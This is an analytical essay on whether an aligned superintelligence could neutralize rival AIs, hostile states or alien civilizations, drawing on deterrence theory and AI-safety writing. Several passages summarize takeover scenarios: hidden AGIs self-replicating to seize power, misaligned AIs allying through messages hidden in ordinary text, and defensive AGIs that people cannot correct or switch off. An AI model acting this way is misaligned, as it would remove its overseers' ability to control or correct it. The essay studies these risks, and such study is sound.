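# Adversaries an aligned superintelligence might be unable to neutralize

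## Who the adversaries are and what it would mean to neutralize them

Research on AI alignment tries to build artificial intelligence whose aims its makers, or humanity at large, would endorse. An aligned superintelligence would have such aims and would also be far more capable than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. It might, for example, design a vaccine in an afternoon because people want one. It could do a great deal to protect people, but its good aims would not change anyone else's. A laboratory in another country could still build a dangerous AI system, a hostile government would still have its missiles, and alien life, if it exists, would be no less dangerous than before.

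Naudé (2023), in *Extraterrestrial Artificial Intelligence*, gives the most distant example of this gap. Even if people solve the alignment problem, he writes, an alien AI would remain a danger, and humans have no obvious way to align its interests with their own. He complains that the philosopher Toby Ord's survey of existential risks (threats of extinction or permanent ruin) dismisses the possibility in a single paragraph. Naudé, an economist, calls his own paper a thought experiment, which is fair because no superintelligence exists and nobody has observed a civilization from another star. Writers on conflict between such agents therefore rely on arguments, simplified mathematical models and analogies, especially with the Cold War's nuclear standoff.

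### Supremacy

Neutralizing an adversary means leaving it permanently unable to do catastrophic harm, by destroying, disarming or containing it. For example, a superintelligence could neutralize a hostile state as a nuclear threat by disabling all its missiles and its means of building more. Persuading the state not to fire would not be enough, because it would still have the missiles.

An agent that could neutralize every rival on Earth would have what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage. The EA Forum wiki entry *Decisive strategic advantage* defines this as superiority sufficient for complete world domination, and adds that it depends on the agent's situation. A technology that would have let an agent conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today.

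*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its supremacy, internal or external, and to control the major features of its domain. A democratic world republic or a world dictatorship could be a singleton. A friendly superintelligent machine would qualify only if no other entity could threaten its existence or thwart its plans. Bostrom says a world government on Earth would not qualify if alien civilizations or independent space colonies were within reach, though he allows that many singletons could exist in the universe if they were too far apart to affect one another.

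By these definitions, a perfectly aligned machine may be nowhere near supremacy, because alignment concerns what a system wants, while being a singleton depends on what it can enforce. A machine that dominates every government on Earth may still not be a singleton if there are other powers in space that it doesn't control. In Bostrom's opinion, intelligent life from Earth will more likely than not eventually form a singleton, whether good or bad.

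### Attack, retaliation and fear

Whether one agent can neutralize another depends partly on the offence–defence balance, that is, on how much an attacker must spend to overcome a given amount of defence. If a state needs $3 million of forces to defeat a neighbour that has spent $1 million on its defences, the balance is 3:1. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, take this example from the political scientist Sean Lynn-Jones and find a hidden assumption in it: if 3 million just beats 1 million, then 6 million must just beat 2 million. Nothing guarantees that. Their own measure divides the defender's investment by the smallest attacking investment that would bring a chosen degree of expected success, and it can change as the defender spends more. (On this measure Lynn-Jones's case scores one third, and a higher score means an easier attack.)

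In Garfinkel and Dafoe's models of ground invasions and of cyberattacks through undiscovered software flaws, growth in spending on both sides helps the attacker while investment is low and the defender once it is high. A wall along a whole border, for example, costs twice as much as a wall along half of it but is worth far more than twice as much, because attackers can go round the half wall. They expect progress in AI and robotics to have a similar effect to growth in spending, because it multiplies the weapons each side can field and the software flaws each side can find. AI could therefore favour attack for a time and defence later. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) adds that the cyber result helps only defenders who actually invest.

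*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists several looser uses of the term, including the stability of a rivalry, the extent of damage and the vulnerability of a target. Even in the strict sense, there is no single balance. Garfinkel and Dafoe tie each one to a particular objective, form of conflict and set of actors, so a finding about software is weak evidence about missiles and even weaker evidence about interstellar fleets.

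The advantage of moving first is separate from the cost of attacking. A first strike opens a war, usually with the aim of destroying the enemy's forces before it can use them. A second strike is retaliation by forces that survived the first, such as a submarine that fires its missiles after its home port has been destroyed. In *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, Wohlstetter (1958) argued that only the ability to strike second deters an attack, and that a large arsenal does not guarantee that ability. He disputed a journalist's claim that ten hydrogen bombs on ten obsolete bombers would deter an enemy with ten thousand missiles. Each bomber, he answered, would have about one chance in a million of surviving the attack, even in an extremely strong shelter at its own site.

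Survival is also only one of six hurdles on his list. A retaliatory force has to

- operate in peacetime at a bearable cost and without accidents or false alarms;
- survive the attack;
- make and communicate the decision to retaliate;
- reach enemy territory;
- penetrate the enemy's active defences, such as fighters and anti-aircraft missiles;
- destroy its targets in spite of shelters and evacuation.

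The retaliating side must clear all of them. An attacker can pick the weakest, and it also picks the day.

Stewart (1967) reached a different conclusion from Wohlstetter's, arguing in *Counterforce, Damage-Limiting, and Deterrence* that deterrence depended on the enemy's belief that the United States could and would strike first, with a retaliatory force in support. The trouble with that posture is that a state facing weapons built to disarm it has a reason to use its own early.

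This is how two agents can enter a Hobbesian trap, in which both would prefer peace but attack because each fears that the other will attack first. The standard example is the war between Athens and Sparta, which, according to Thucydides, neither side wanted but both came to think inevitable. Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, examined whether such fears could multiply between two players who reason correctly. Baliga and Sjöström (2011), in *The Hobbesian Trap*, give a model in which they do. Two leaders choose at the same moment whether to attack or hold back. If both hold back, both get zero. An attacker loses c but gains μ if the other side held back. A leader who holds back and is attacked loses d, which is larger than μ. Each leader knows his own c and can only guess at the other's. If his c is below μ, he attacks whatever the other leader does. If it is between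 μ and d, he prefers to hold back only if the other leader does too.

To see how the fear spreads, suppose μ is 1, d is 10, and c is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 8. Only one leader in eight attacks out of greed. But the chance of meeting that one makes attacking the better choice for every leader whose c is below about 2.1. The chance of meeting one of those leaders raises the threshold to 3.4, and the same reasoning then raises it to 4.8, to 6.4 and past 8. Everyone attacks, although seven leaders in eight would have kept the peace with a partner they could trust. In the model this happens whenever even the most reluctant leader would rather attack than be attacked while holding back. Baliga and Sjöström also show that when the gain from surprise is small enough, exchanging messages that don't affect the payoffs can bring the probability of peace close to one.

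### Three classes of adversary

An aligned superintelligence might be unable to remove an adversary that is nearly as strong as it is, that can retaliate, that is too far away, or that it hasn't detected.

| Adversary | Near-equal strength | Power to retaliate | Distance | Leader's ignorance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned or rival AI built elsewhere | A project only months behind | Control of weapons, power grids or networks | Slight, until copies leave Earth | Secret projects, hidden copies |
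| Hostile state | AI of its own | Nuclear forces that survive a first strike | Slight | Concealed submarines, missiles or laboratories |
| Civilization or AI from another star | Possibly far ahead | Colonies or probes beyond the attacker's reach | Light-years; all news is years old | Silence, or signals that resemble noise |

The AI systems in the first row are either misaligned systems, which pursue aims that nobody endorsed, or rivals, which may serve their makers faithfully and still be hostile to everyone else. Either kind could be hard to remove because software is easy to copy. Destroying the data centre where a system runs achieves little if a copy is running somewhere the leader has not found.

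A hostile state without advanced AI is the clearest case of an adversary that is weaker in almost every respect but may still be impossible to remove safely. It needs only enough surviving warheads to make the attempt unacceptable, and that number may be very small for an aligned system, which counts the deaths of the people it protects as a loss. However, by Wohlstetter's arithmetic, a small force in known positions may not survive at all. A state with its own capable AI belongs in both of the first two rows.

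There is only conjecture about adversaries from other stars. Naudé reasons that any advanced civilization humans meet will probably be an artificial intelligence, perhaps with a head start of hundreds of millions of years, and that its messages might be so compressed that humans could not tell them from noise. He also suggests communication by quantum entanglement, but this conflicts with the standard result that entanglement alone cannot carry a message. The economist Ivliev, whose proposal Universe Today reported, argues that civilizations run by AI do not build the huge visible structures that astronomers have failed to find. If either is right, the failure to detect signals or structures is weak evidence that no such civilizations exist.

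Distance protects both sides from each other's fleets, but messages can still cross it. Turchin's *Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Extra-Terrestrial Intelligence* rates the risk of an alien invasion as minuscule but puts a "SETI-attack" among the largest risks from aliens. Naudé describes one such danger, a broadcast computer program that takes over any civilization that downloads and runs it. An aligned superintelligence might be unable to do anything about the sender, but it could refuse to run the program.

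### Removing a threat and living with one

That refusal would protect people without neutralizing anyone, and most forms of security do the same. Destroying or disarming an adversary removes the threat. Containing an adversary leaves it in existence but unable to do harm, as when a dangerous AI is confined to a sealed computer. Containment counts as neutralization only if it is permanent and does not depend on the adversary's consent. An adversary that could escape but stays put because it fears the consequences is only being deterred.

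Deterrence leaves an adversary able to do harm but gives it a reason not to. *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980) distinguishes deterring an adversary from compelling it to act. A driver who parks across a road deters the next driver, who must decide whether to collide. If the second driver threatens to ram the parked car unless it moves, that threat is much harder to make believable. By the same logic, an aligned superintelligence would find it easier to deter a rival from launching an attack than to frighten it into shutting itself down.

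Schelling also points out that a threat can work even if nobody firmly intends to carry it out. Both sides know that a crisis raises the chance of war through accident, panic or false alarm. This makes deterrence more believable but less safe. He remarks that surviving one turn of Russian roulette is no reason to think the game harmless. A 0.1 per cent annual risk of catastrophic war looks tolerable to a government, but if that risk stays constant, the chance of at least one such war over a thousand years is about 63 per cent. A superintelligence might plan on that timescale.

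The burden of deterrence depends on the offence–defence balance. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defence has a large advantage, because a small arsenal is then enough to keep the peace. They do worst when offence has a moderate advantage, because they must arm heavily and the wars that still occur are longer and more destructive. A very large offensive advantage makes war likely, but the wars tend to be smaller and quicker.

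Settling with an adversary means giving it something it values, such as computing power or a share of the resources of space, in return for peace. This requires credible commitments from both sides, meaning promises that the other side has reason to believe. Avoiding an adversary means staying out of its reach or sight, which fails if the adversary comes looking. A superintelligence that could not neutralize any of its adversaries might still keep people safe in these ways for a very long time, but their safety would continue to depend on what the adversaries chose to do.

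### Five views of the outcome

The most confident view is that the first project to reach superintelligence will turn its lead into a decisive strategic advantage and win permanently. Others worry that an aligned system may fail to stop its rivals, even if it is powerful. Some expect rivals to deter each other. Under one such proposal, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), states would threaten to sabotage any project that bids for AI dominance. Others hope for bargaining, because they think superintelligences would find war wasteful and might agree on a value merger, in which agents with different goals hand their resources to a successor that pursues a compromise between them. The bleakest view is the dark forest argument that civilizations unsure of each other's intentions should stay hidden and destroy any other they find. Naudé supports this argument with two simple games.

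More than one of these views can be true, either at different times or of different adversaries at the same time. Rival AI projects might deter each other for some years until one pulled ahead or all of them merged. The winner would be the most powerful actor on Earth, but it might still be unable to disarm the last nuclear state without losing a city. It might also keep its radio transmitters off in case something beyond Earth was listening.

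## The view that the first superintelligence wins for good

The case for a permanent winner starts from the prospect that AI will do AI research. Each improvement would then help to produce the next, and the project that got there first might pull away from the others before they could react. Bostrom made this case in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), and Katja Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, summarized the relevant chapter for an online reading group. Set out in full, the argument has five steps:

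1. A lead in AI grows, because AI speeds up AI research.
2. The leader turns its larger lead into military or economic dominance.
3. It chooses to use that dominance against its rivals.
4. It stops every later project from catching up.
5. The resulting order lasts.

This view depends mostly on the lead growing, because otherwise the leader has little to turn into dominance. Technologies don't usually give anyone such a lead, so anyone who expects a single team to win has to explain what makes AI different. In a guest contribution to Grace's notes, AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano explains that new technologies normally spread through the whole world, or at least through a country or a wartime coalition, because a small group with an advantage still does research more slowly than everyone else together. He estimates that a team with a budget of a billion dollars would have to become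 about 10,000 times more productive to outcompete the rest of the world. Even then, its output would be worth about $10 trillion, a modest fraction of the world's.

### How a lead could grow

Bostrom's explanation is the speed of the takeoff, his term for the climb from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. He compares the takeoff's length with the usual gap between competitors. In six races between the United States and the Soviet Union, including those for the fission bomb, the satellite and the intercontinental missile, the gap ranged from about one month to five years. If a takeoff lasts only days, the leader will almost certainly finish before anyone else begins, but several projects will probably go through it at the same time if it lasts decades.

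A takeoff of about a year may or may not leave one project decisively ahead. Bostrom's argument that it could relies on progress accelerating after the crossover, the point after which the AI itself does most of the work of improving the AI. If the leading project takes nine months to get from human level to the crossover and three more to reach superintelligence, it finishes in month 12. A rival that starts six months later and progresses at the same pace reaches the crossover only in month 15. But Grace points out that before the crossover most of the improvement comes from the rest of the world, which suggests that the rest of the world is improving about as fast during those months.

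Accelerating growth widens the relative gap between two economies. If both grow exponentially at the same rate and one starts 1.1 times as large as the other, it stays 1.1 times as large. But AI might let an economy turn its output into more workers, who produce more output, so that a larger economy also grows faster in percentage terms. A simple model of this is dx/dt = x², where x is the economy's size and t is time. Its solution is x(t) = x₀/(1 − x₀t), where x₀ is the starting size.

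| Time | Leader | Follower | Leader's size relative to follower's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| 0.5 | 2.4 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| 0.8 | 9.2 | 5.0 | 1.8 |
| 0.9 | 110 | 10 | 11 |

The leader's size becomes infinite shortly after time 0.9, so the equation must stop describing any real economy before then. It also leaves out trade between the two economies, the copying of technology and any limit on resources. Although the gap in size grows rapidly, the follower is always about 0.09 units of time behind, and it reaches a size of 110 itself at time 0.99. The leader's elevenfold advantage matters only for what the leader can do with it before the follower reaches that size.

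In his essay *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo accepted, for the sake of argument, Christiano's prediction that AI will resemble the Industrial Revolution but run 10 to 100 times faster. Kokotajlo reckoned that a technological lead of 30 years would have been enough to conquer the world in the industrial era, and gave the example of the Germany of 1939 attacking the world of 1910. Germany would also have had to find its fuel and spare parts in 1910. If everything happens 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of between four months and three years should be enough. Leads of that size are fairly common, he argued, and a company that kept its discoveries secret might hold on to one for several years.

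He withdrew the last part of this argument in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021), where DSA stands for decisive strategic advantage. He wrote that he had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. A project with 300 secret ideas is three years ahead of a rival that discovers 100 a year. If the rival speeds up to 1,000 a year, the same 300 ideas give a lead of less than four months. To stay three years ahead, the project would need 3,000 secret ideas, and it is unlikely to build up that many if most progress comes from public discoveries that help both sides.

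One reader asked whether the number of ideas, rather than the delay, might decide wars. Kokotajlo allowed that it might, but on his own figures the original argument still fails. A 30-year lead at the old pace amounts to 3,000 ideas, ten times what the leader has. He still thinks one corporation might win if it did about 30 per cent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years. Christiano agrees that a major power could pull ahead and eventually win a war easily. They differ mainly over whether anything smaller could.

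### Outgrowing everyone else

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), by Tom Davidson, examines whether the country leading in AI could come to produce more than 99 per cent of the world's output without attacking anyone. Davidson starts from the same kind of equation and adds what it leaves out. He thinks that with advanced enough technology, AI labour and physical infrastructure could both double within weeks, though he acknowledges that most economists do not expect human-level AI to speed up growth significantly.

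Trade makes blocs matter more than countries. If a leader of size 1.1 faces two followers of size 1.0 that trade freely enough to grow like a single economy of size 2.0, the followers win. A country therefore needs more than half of world output initially to outgrow everyone else, and the United States has about a quarter. Davidson thinks the United States could reach more than half. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and he estimates that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70 per cent. (The eightfold rise is applied to the ratio of US output to the rest of the world's, which would go from 1 to 3 to 8 to 3, because a 25 per cent share cannot itself grow eightfold.) The United States and its allies together already have more than half.

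No country can make everything it needs, either. The American chip industry, for example, depends on machines from the Dutch company ASML. Davidson imagines that a sudden end to trade might cut everyone's output to a third, but he doubts this would stop a determined leader. If economies were doubling every year or faster, they would soon recover, and threatening to stop trading might win the leader such good terms that it never had to stop.

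Davidson sees the copying of technology as a more serious obstacle to one country outgrowing the world. Followers can grow quickly by adopting what others have invented, as Japan and China did in the twentieth century. He expects American AI companies to compete to sell their systems abroad. An American AI might, for example, teach workers in a German factory to build better robots, which could then build more robots in Germany. To prevent this, the US government would have to forbid American companies from making many profitable sales. Davidson concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the world, but only through a large and well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. He thinks a bloc of the United States and its allies that shuts out authoritarian states is most likely to make that effort.

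A reader commenting on the LessWrong copy of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* was more confident, arguing that even a small nation could outgrow the rest if it had a large enough head start and nobody attacked or blockaded it. Once AI systems do all the sensitive research, the reader argued, no human employee will know the secrets and no human spy will be able to get a job doing the research. This argument addresses espionage better than commerce, because a foreign customer can still take a robot apart to learn how it works.

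A company might guard its technology more tightly than a country would, but it would start with much less physical capital. Davidson supposes that a company acquires $1 trillion of factories and robots and has nine months before its rivals catch up in AI. To overtake the rest of the world's $400 trillion of physical capital in that time, the company's capital would have to double every month, reaching $512 trillion. He originally thought this unlikely, because he had estimated elsewhere that physical capital would double about once a year after human-level AI. At that rate the company would need almost nine years, even if the rest of the world's capital didn't grow. In a later note he says faster doubling now seems more plausible to him, because AI would already have gone through a burst of self-improvement.

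### Military dominance

In *Situational Awareness* (2024), the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner expects the advantage to be military as well as economic. His main example is the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and ample time to dig in, but the American-led coalition had weapons and sensors that were 20 to 30 years ahead. By his figures, 292 coalition troops and 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis died, and the coalition lost 31 tanks while Iraq lost more than 3,000. The ground war took 100 hours. He argues that superintelligence could pack a century of military progress into less than ten years, so a lead of one to three years would be as decisive as the coalition's. If AI improved itself very quickly, a lead of a few months might be enough.

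The Gulf War supports the claim that a technological lead can destroy an army. It is weaker evidence about lasting control, since the United States had at least as large a lead over the Taliban and left Afghanistan to them after twenty years. Iraq also had no nuclear weapons. Aschenbrenner believes that a superintelligence could disarm even a nuclear state by finding its submarines with better sensors and sabotaging its missiles with tiny drones. If he is wrong, a leader with every other kind of superiority could still be unable to neutralize its most dangerous rivals.

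### Whether the leader would use its advantage

The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949, and Bostrom thinks it may have had a decisive military advantage, or been able to get one. Some prominent people, including the philosopher Bertrand Russell, urged it to threaten or launch a first strike to keep others from building the bomb. Others wanted it to bargain for a strong world government with a nuclear monopoly. The United States proposed international control of nuclear technology in the Baruch Plan of 1946, but the Soviet Union rejected the plan. The Americans did not use force, and within a few years they had a nuclear rival.

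In Grace's summary, Bostrom expects a superintelligence to be more likely than a human group to use a decisive advantage to form a singleton. One reason, according to a member of the reading group, is that a government would probably decline an even chance of ruling the world or being destroyed, while an AI that has no aversion to risk and wants the resources of the whole reachable universe might accept.

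That reasoning fits a misaligned system better than an aligned one. An aligned superintelligence would care about the people who might die in a conquest, and its makers might not endorse conquest at all. However, a leader could use its power more narrowly. Kokotajlo suggests that a project with an aligned AI might help the United Nations enforce a ban on unauthorized AI projects. Aschenbrenner wants the United States and its allies to use their lead to enforce safety rules, much as they offered help with civilian nuclear power in exchange for promises not to build bombs. He calls this the only path that has been shown to work. The nuclear arrangement worked imperfectly. India, Pakistan and North Korea all tested nuclear weapons after the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968, and an AI regime with the same record would allow three dangerous projects to succeed.

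There might also be nobody in a position to choose. Grace notes that a company could sell versions of its AI to many organizations, each of which would adapt its copy to its own aims. The AI would then be widely used, but no single agent would have a decisive advantage.

### Making the lead permanent

A technological lead should end eventually, because the leader will run out of things to invent and the others will catch up. Davidson thinks a country could stay dominant anyway by taking the resources of the solar system first. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. If a country with 90 per cent of world output took 90 per cent of the energy and materials in space, it would keep them after everyone else had learned its methods. A country that wasn't already dominant could become so this way only if its share of the resources was much larger than its share of output, say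 90 per cent of the resources with 60 per cent of the output. Davidson leaves open whether a country could do this. Other countries might anticipate the attempt and try to stop it.

For the order to last, the leader's government would also have to last. Holden Karnofsky had argued that this could be the most important century in history. In his Cold Takes post *Weak point in "most important century"*, he wrote that one of the weakest parts of his case was "lock-in", the idea that advanced AI could make societies stable for billions of years. He called his own treatment hand-wavy, and had only some informal notes by the physicist Jess Riedel to support it. Riedel then wrote a much longer treatment with Lukas Finnveden and Carl Shulman, Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023).

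One argument for this view starts with the reasons past governments fell: foreign intervention, the ageing and death of rulers, social or technological change, and rebellion. A world government run by AI would face no foreign states. Its AI systems would not grow old, and it would not depend on soldiers or officials who might join a coup. It could also preserve its founding values very precisely by keeping many copies of the data and going by the majority wherever they differ. If each copy independently has a 1 per cent chance of an error at a given point, the majority of three copies will be wrong about 0.03 per cent of the time, and the majority of five about 0.001 per cent.

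Perfect storage wouldn't stop an AI from changing its mind as it learned. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest that the institution could restart an untouched copy of the original system, tell it what it needed to know about a new problem and ask for its judgment. If necessary, the institution could deal with enemies by assigning an AI to watch every person and every AI it did not trust. They think much less surveillance would probably be enough, as long as nobody could build weapons of mass destruction, create an institution of similar strength or leave for unclaimed parts of space. They are less sure about computer security, because a world with one central power might be vulnerable to attacks that could not bring down a world with many powers.

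They are especially confident that such an institution could last for millions of years on Earth. Leaving aliens aside, they think it more likely than not that a society could be made stable for a trillion years. They are estimating what is feasible, and say little about how likely anyone is to do it. They also assume that the AI systems are reliably aligned with the institution's aims and that the institution already has uncontested military and economic dominance. So even if they are right, a first mover still has to win that dominance by some other means.

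The first superintelligence would also be first only on Earth. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman explicitly except alien civilizations, which might be as strong as the institution or stronger when the two first met. Bostrom's estimate of what a singleton could achieve in space also assumes no opponents. According to *Superintelligence 8*, a later instalment of the reading group, he thinks even human intelligence would be enough to take over much of the accessible universe, given patience, caution about existential risks, unity and no opposition. With opponents, the outcome would also depend on their strength.

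The usual reply is that any other civilizations are far away. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think it will probably be billions of years before anyone from Earth sees one. If neither side could then take or destroy what the other already held, both could keep their territory and their values. They say it is difficult to predict what would happen if invasion or destruction were possible.

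## The view that an aligned system may fail to stop its rivals

An aligned superintelligence might be built first and then decline to conquer anyone, or it might try to disarm its rivals and fail. In either case, a bad superintelligence would eventually exist alongside it. Several writers on AI safety doubt that the good one could protect people.

### Why defence might need extreme measures

In *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* (2022), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues that powerful good AGIs would often fail to stop bad ones. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do.) He thinks that attack is often easier than defence, that a good AGI might be short of resources, and that people might not trust it enough to let it do what was necessary. In *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* (2024),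 Seth Herd describes Byrnes's central scenario as a misaligned AGI setting off a nuclear war before anyone has made society and its computer networks harder to attack.

Byrnes doesn't expect better cybersecurity, international coordination or sturdier infrastructure to solve the problem. He sees only more drastic options:

- use force to prevent anyone from creating an AGI;
- defend the world with friendly AGIs that people cannot correct or switch off;
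- build an enormous defence system after an AGI has already caused a catastrophe.

He thinks some of these measures may be technically possible but that none is likely to happen. An AGI that is both safe and strong enough is hard to build, and responsible people would hesitate to use one aggressively. The measures would also have to work almost perfectly, since a ban that stopped 99 projects out of 100 would still let one through.

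In a later essay, *Four visions of Transformative AI success*, Byrnes distinguishes helper AIs, which do what a human supervisor wants, from autonomous AIs, which do what they think best. He is strongly pessimistic that people with helpers could defend themselves against a ruthless AGI, though he adds that reasonable people can disagree. He finds the danger much less dire if the good AIs are autonomous, because they could invent technology and copy and improve themselves without waiting for anyone's approval. But if their values were bad, nobody could correct them. An aligned superintelligence has good aims by definition, but the people who must decide whether to let it act autonomously can't be sure they have built one.

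### Copying a rival's strategy

Paul Christiano started from a more hopeful idea in a 2019 essay, the strategy-stealing assumption. It holds that whatever an unaligned AI could do to gain influence over the long-run future, people with similar resources and aligned AI could do something equivalent and gain about as much. The name comes from games in which an extra move never hurts. The second player in such a game cannot have a winning strategy, because the first player could make any move and then use that strategy, and they cannot both win.

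Suppose a misaligned AI controls 1 per cent of the world's resources and people control the other 99. The people can be treated as 99 groups, each with the same resources as the AI. If every group can pursue influence as well as the AI can, each should end up with about as much, and people should keep about 99 per cent of the influence over the future.

Christiano also described ways the assumption could fail. Aligning an AI may make it less capable, so that it would be weaker than a misaligned AI with the same resources. People are fragile and need breathable air, which a misaligned AI doesn't. A misaligned AI may also be better at manipulating people than aligned AIs are at protecting them, or better at making threats and deals. And many people would rather use their resources to live well than to gain influence over the distant future.

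Some strategies are hard for defenders to copy. A misaligned AI's best plan might be to kill nearly everyone in one surprise attack. The defenders' equivalent is to destroy that AI by surprise, but they have to know that it exists and where it is. An AI that needs its users' approval also can't use a strategy they don't understand.

The 99 per cent argument also requires that whatever one side loses, the other gains, but war can ruin both. Suppose an aligned system and a rival are equally strong, and a war between them would destroy everything with probability 0.4 and otherwise give each an even chance of victory. The rival values victory at 1 and everything else at 0, so fighting is worth 0.3 to it and surrender is worth nothing. The aligned system also values victory at 1 but values defeat at 0.5, because the rival would leave some people alive. Fighting is worth 0.45 to it (0.3 × 1 + 0.3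 × 0.5), less than the 0.5 it gets by surrendering. It would therefore surrender to an equally strong rival, because it cares more about what the war would destroy.

### Limits that bind one side

The law can also put an aligned system at a disadvantage. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* (Barten and Martin, 2025) points out that a hostile AI can spread to every server it hacks and hire accomplices with stolen money. A defensive AI that obeys its owners can do neither, because its owners have to obey the law.

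How much a defensive AI could do would depend on its legal form. A security company's AI could protect its clients' computers but might have few rights elsewhere. A police AI could act only in its own territory and only after someone had broken a law, so it could not stop an AI that took power entirely by legal persuasion. A military or intelligence AI could act abroad, but at the risk of starting a war. An AI that had taken over the functions of a state could do whatever the constitution allowed, but voters might never accept one. Lawmakers could give defensive AIs more freedom, though Barten and Martin worry that looser rules would threaten citizens too. They also imagine a public backlash so strong that a defensive AI could continue committing minor legal violations only by taking over the world.

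Their "single domain theorem" states that if an attacker can win in one domain, and winning there is sufficient for a takeover, then the whole defence fails. This is close to a tautology. The hard part is showing that such a domain exists, and they find an extremely deadly biological weapon a plausible example. Three independent layers of defence that each stop 90 per cent of one kind of attack let through only one in a thousand, but layers that protect against hacking do nothing against a new disease.

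Barten, founder of the campaign group Existential Risk Observatory, has also argued that a defensive AI could lose by staying on Earth. Its owners might not want it to colonize space, or might have no mandate to allow it. A hostile AI that escaped from Earth could use resources in space to build a laser with a beam wider than the planet, or to steer a large asteroid towards Earth. He concludes that if resources can bring a decisive strategic advantage, defenders must mobilize enough of them to beat any weapon that could be built from the rest.

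Barten described this as a quick draft. One reader objected that a projectile from Earth could easily wreck a huge, thin structure in space, so the defender might have the advantage at first. Barten tended to agree, but replied that the same argument applies to an AI that gathers its resources further out.

### When many people have one

Herd's scenario begins after people have solved technical alignment. He expects the first AGIs to follow their owners' orders, partly because the people who run AGI projects like power and partly because obedience seems easier to engineer than good values. AGI then spreads to more owners unless someone performs a pivotal act, a drastic step that stops anyone else from building a dangerous AI. Sooner or later an owner tells his AGI to hide, build self-replicating factories, make itself more intelligent and take over, and Herd thinks whoever attacks first would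 probably win.

A reader replied that anyone who takes over the world with a first attack must then stop others from building new AIs, which is itself a pivotal act. If a pivotal act is too hard, a villain's victory won't last. Herd accepted that both need the same abilities, but he expects the worst owner to use them first, because a decent person wouldn't start by ordering a secret robot army. He also came to think that the first groups with AGI would probably attempt a pivotal act, even a risky one.

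If resources grow exponentially, a leader that restrains its own growth can lose even a large lead. Suppose a hidden rival starts with a thousandth of the leader's resources and doubles them every month. The leader doubles its own only every two months, because its owners won't let it cover farmland with factories. The rival catches up after about 20 months.

### One AI or many

Whether the future will contain one dominant AI or several is what the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein call the polarity problem. More exactly, the problem is to estimate the probability that a single superintelligence will shape the future, given that at least one power-seeking AGI exists. In their simplest model, the first AGI prepares an attack while the second, which started later, prepares a defence. The first wins if

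attack time < lag + defence time.

The time an AGI takes to become powerful doesn't affect the outcome, because it is the same for both. If the second AGI starts 60 days later, an attack takes 6 days to prepare and a defence takes 3, the first wins easily, because its attack is ready after 6 days and the second's defence only after 63. But if the first is an aligned system whose government needs another 60 days to authorize the attack, it can attack only after 66 days, and the rival survives. The model assumes that an attack always succeeds against an AGI without a finished defence and never succeeds against one with it. It also leaves out bargaining.

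Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively think that many AIs would be safer than one. If only a tenth of AGIs are aligned, a world with one dominant AGI has a 10 per cent chance of getting an aligned one, while a world with a hundred would have about ten on humanity's side. They acknowledge that people might die in wars among the AIs, and that if such wars were persistent enough, gambling on a single AGI might be better.

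The same kind of arithmetic can support the opposite conclusion. Suppose an aligned superintelligence allows ten later projects to go ahead, and each is aligned with an independent probability of 0.9. The chance that at least one is misaligned is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent. Bringing it below 1 per cent would require a probability of alignment of about 99.9 per cent for each project. However, the chance that misaligned systems are a majority of the ten is only about 1 in 7,000. Every additional project therefore adds to the danger if one misaligned system can do catastrophic harm in spite of all the aligned ones, but ten projects are much safer than one if misaligned systems need a majority to do such harm.

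These odds also depend on whether the projects fail independently. Laboratories use similar methods and may make the same mistakes. If all ten projects succeeded or failed together, the chance of at least one misaligned system would fall from 65 per cent to 10 per cent, but the chance of a misaligned majority would rise to 10 per cent.

### Whether misaligned AIs would join forces

A few bad AIs would be more dangerous if they worked together. In *AI could defeat all of us combined*, Karnofsky argues that AI systems no more intelligent than people could still defeat humanity if they came to outnumber people, controlled more resources and coordinated. Some people hope that misaligned AIs would be too hostile to one another to coordinate, so that humans could play them off against each other.

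*A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* rejects the hope that people could play misaligned superintelligences against each other. It compares people to a tribe that tries to exploit the rivalry between two colonial powers. The colonizers hate each other far more than they hate the tribe, but they talk to each other far more often and understand each other better. By the time one of them has considered the tribe's offer, the other has heard about it and made a better one. Superintelligences could negotiate even faster, perhaps in messages hidden inside ordinary text, and might agree to merge their values.

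This is a good argument against relying on clever supervision of several misaligned AIs. It is weaker if one of the superintelligences is aligned, because people have a representative that can negotiate as quickly as the others. The essay assumes that nobody has built an aligned superintelligence.

A reader of the essay replied that partly aligned AIs would naturally form a coalition around their shared concern for humanity, as the Allies did around democracy in the Second World War. The misaligned AIs might then form a counter-coalition, but only out of necessity. The war is an awkward example because the Soviet Union made a pact with Germany in 1939, then fought beside Britain and the United States from 1941. It joined them because Germany had invaded it, not because its values had changed.

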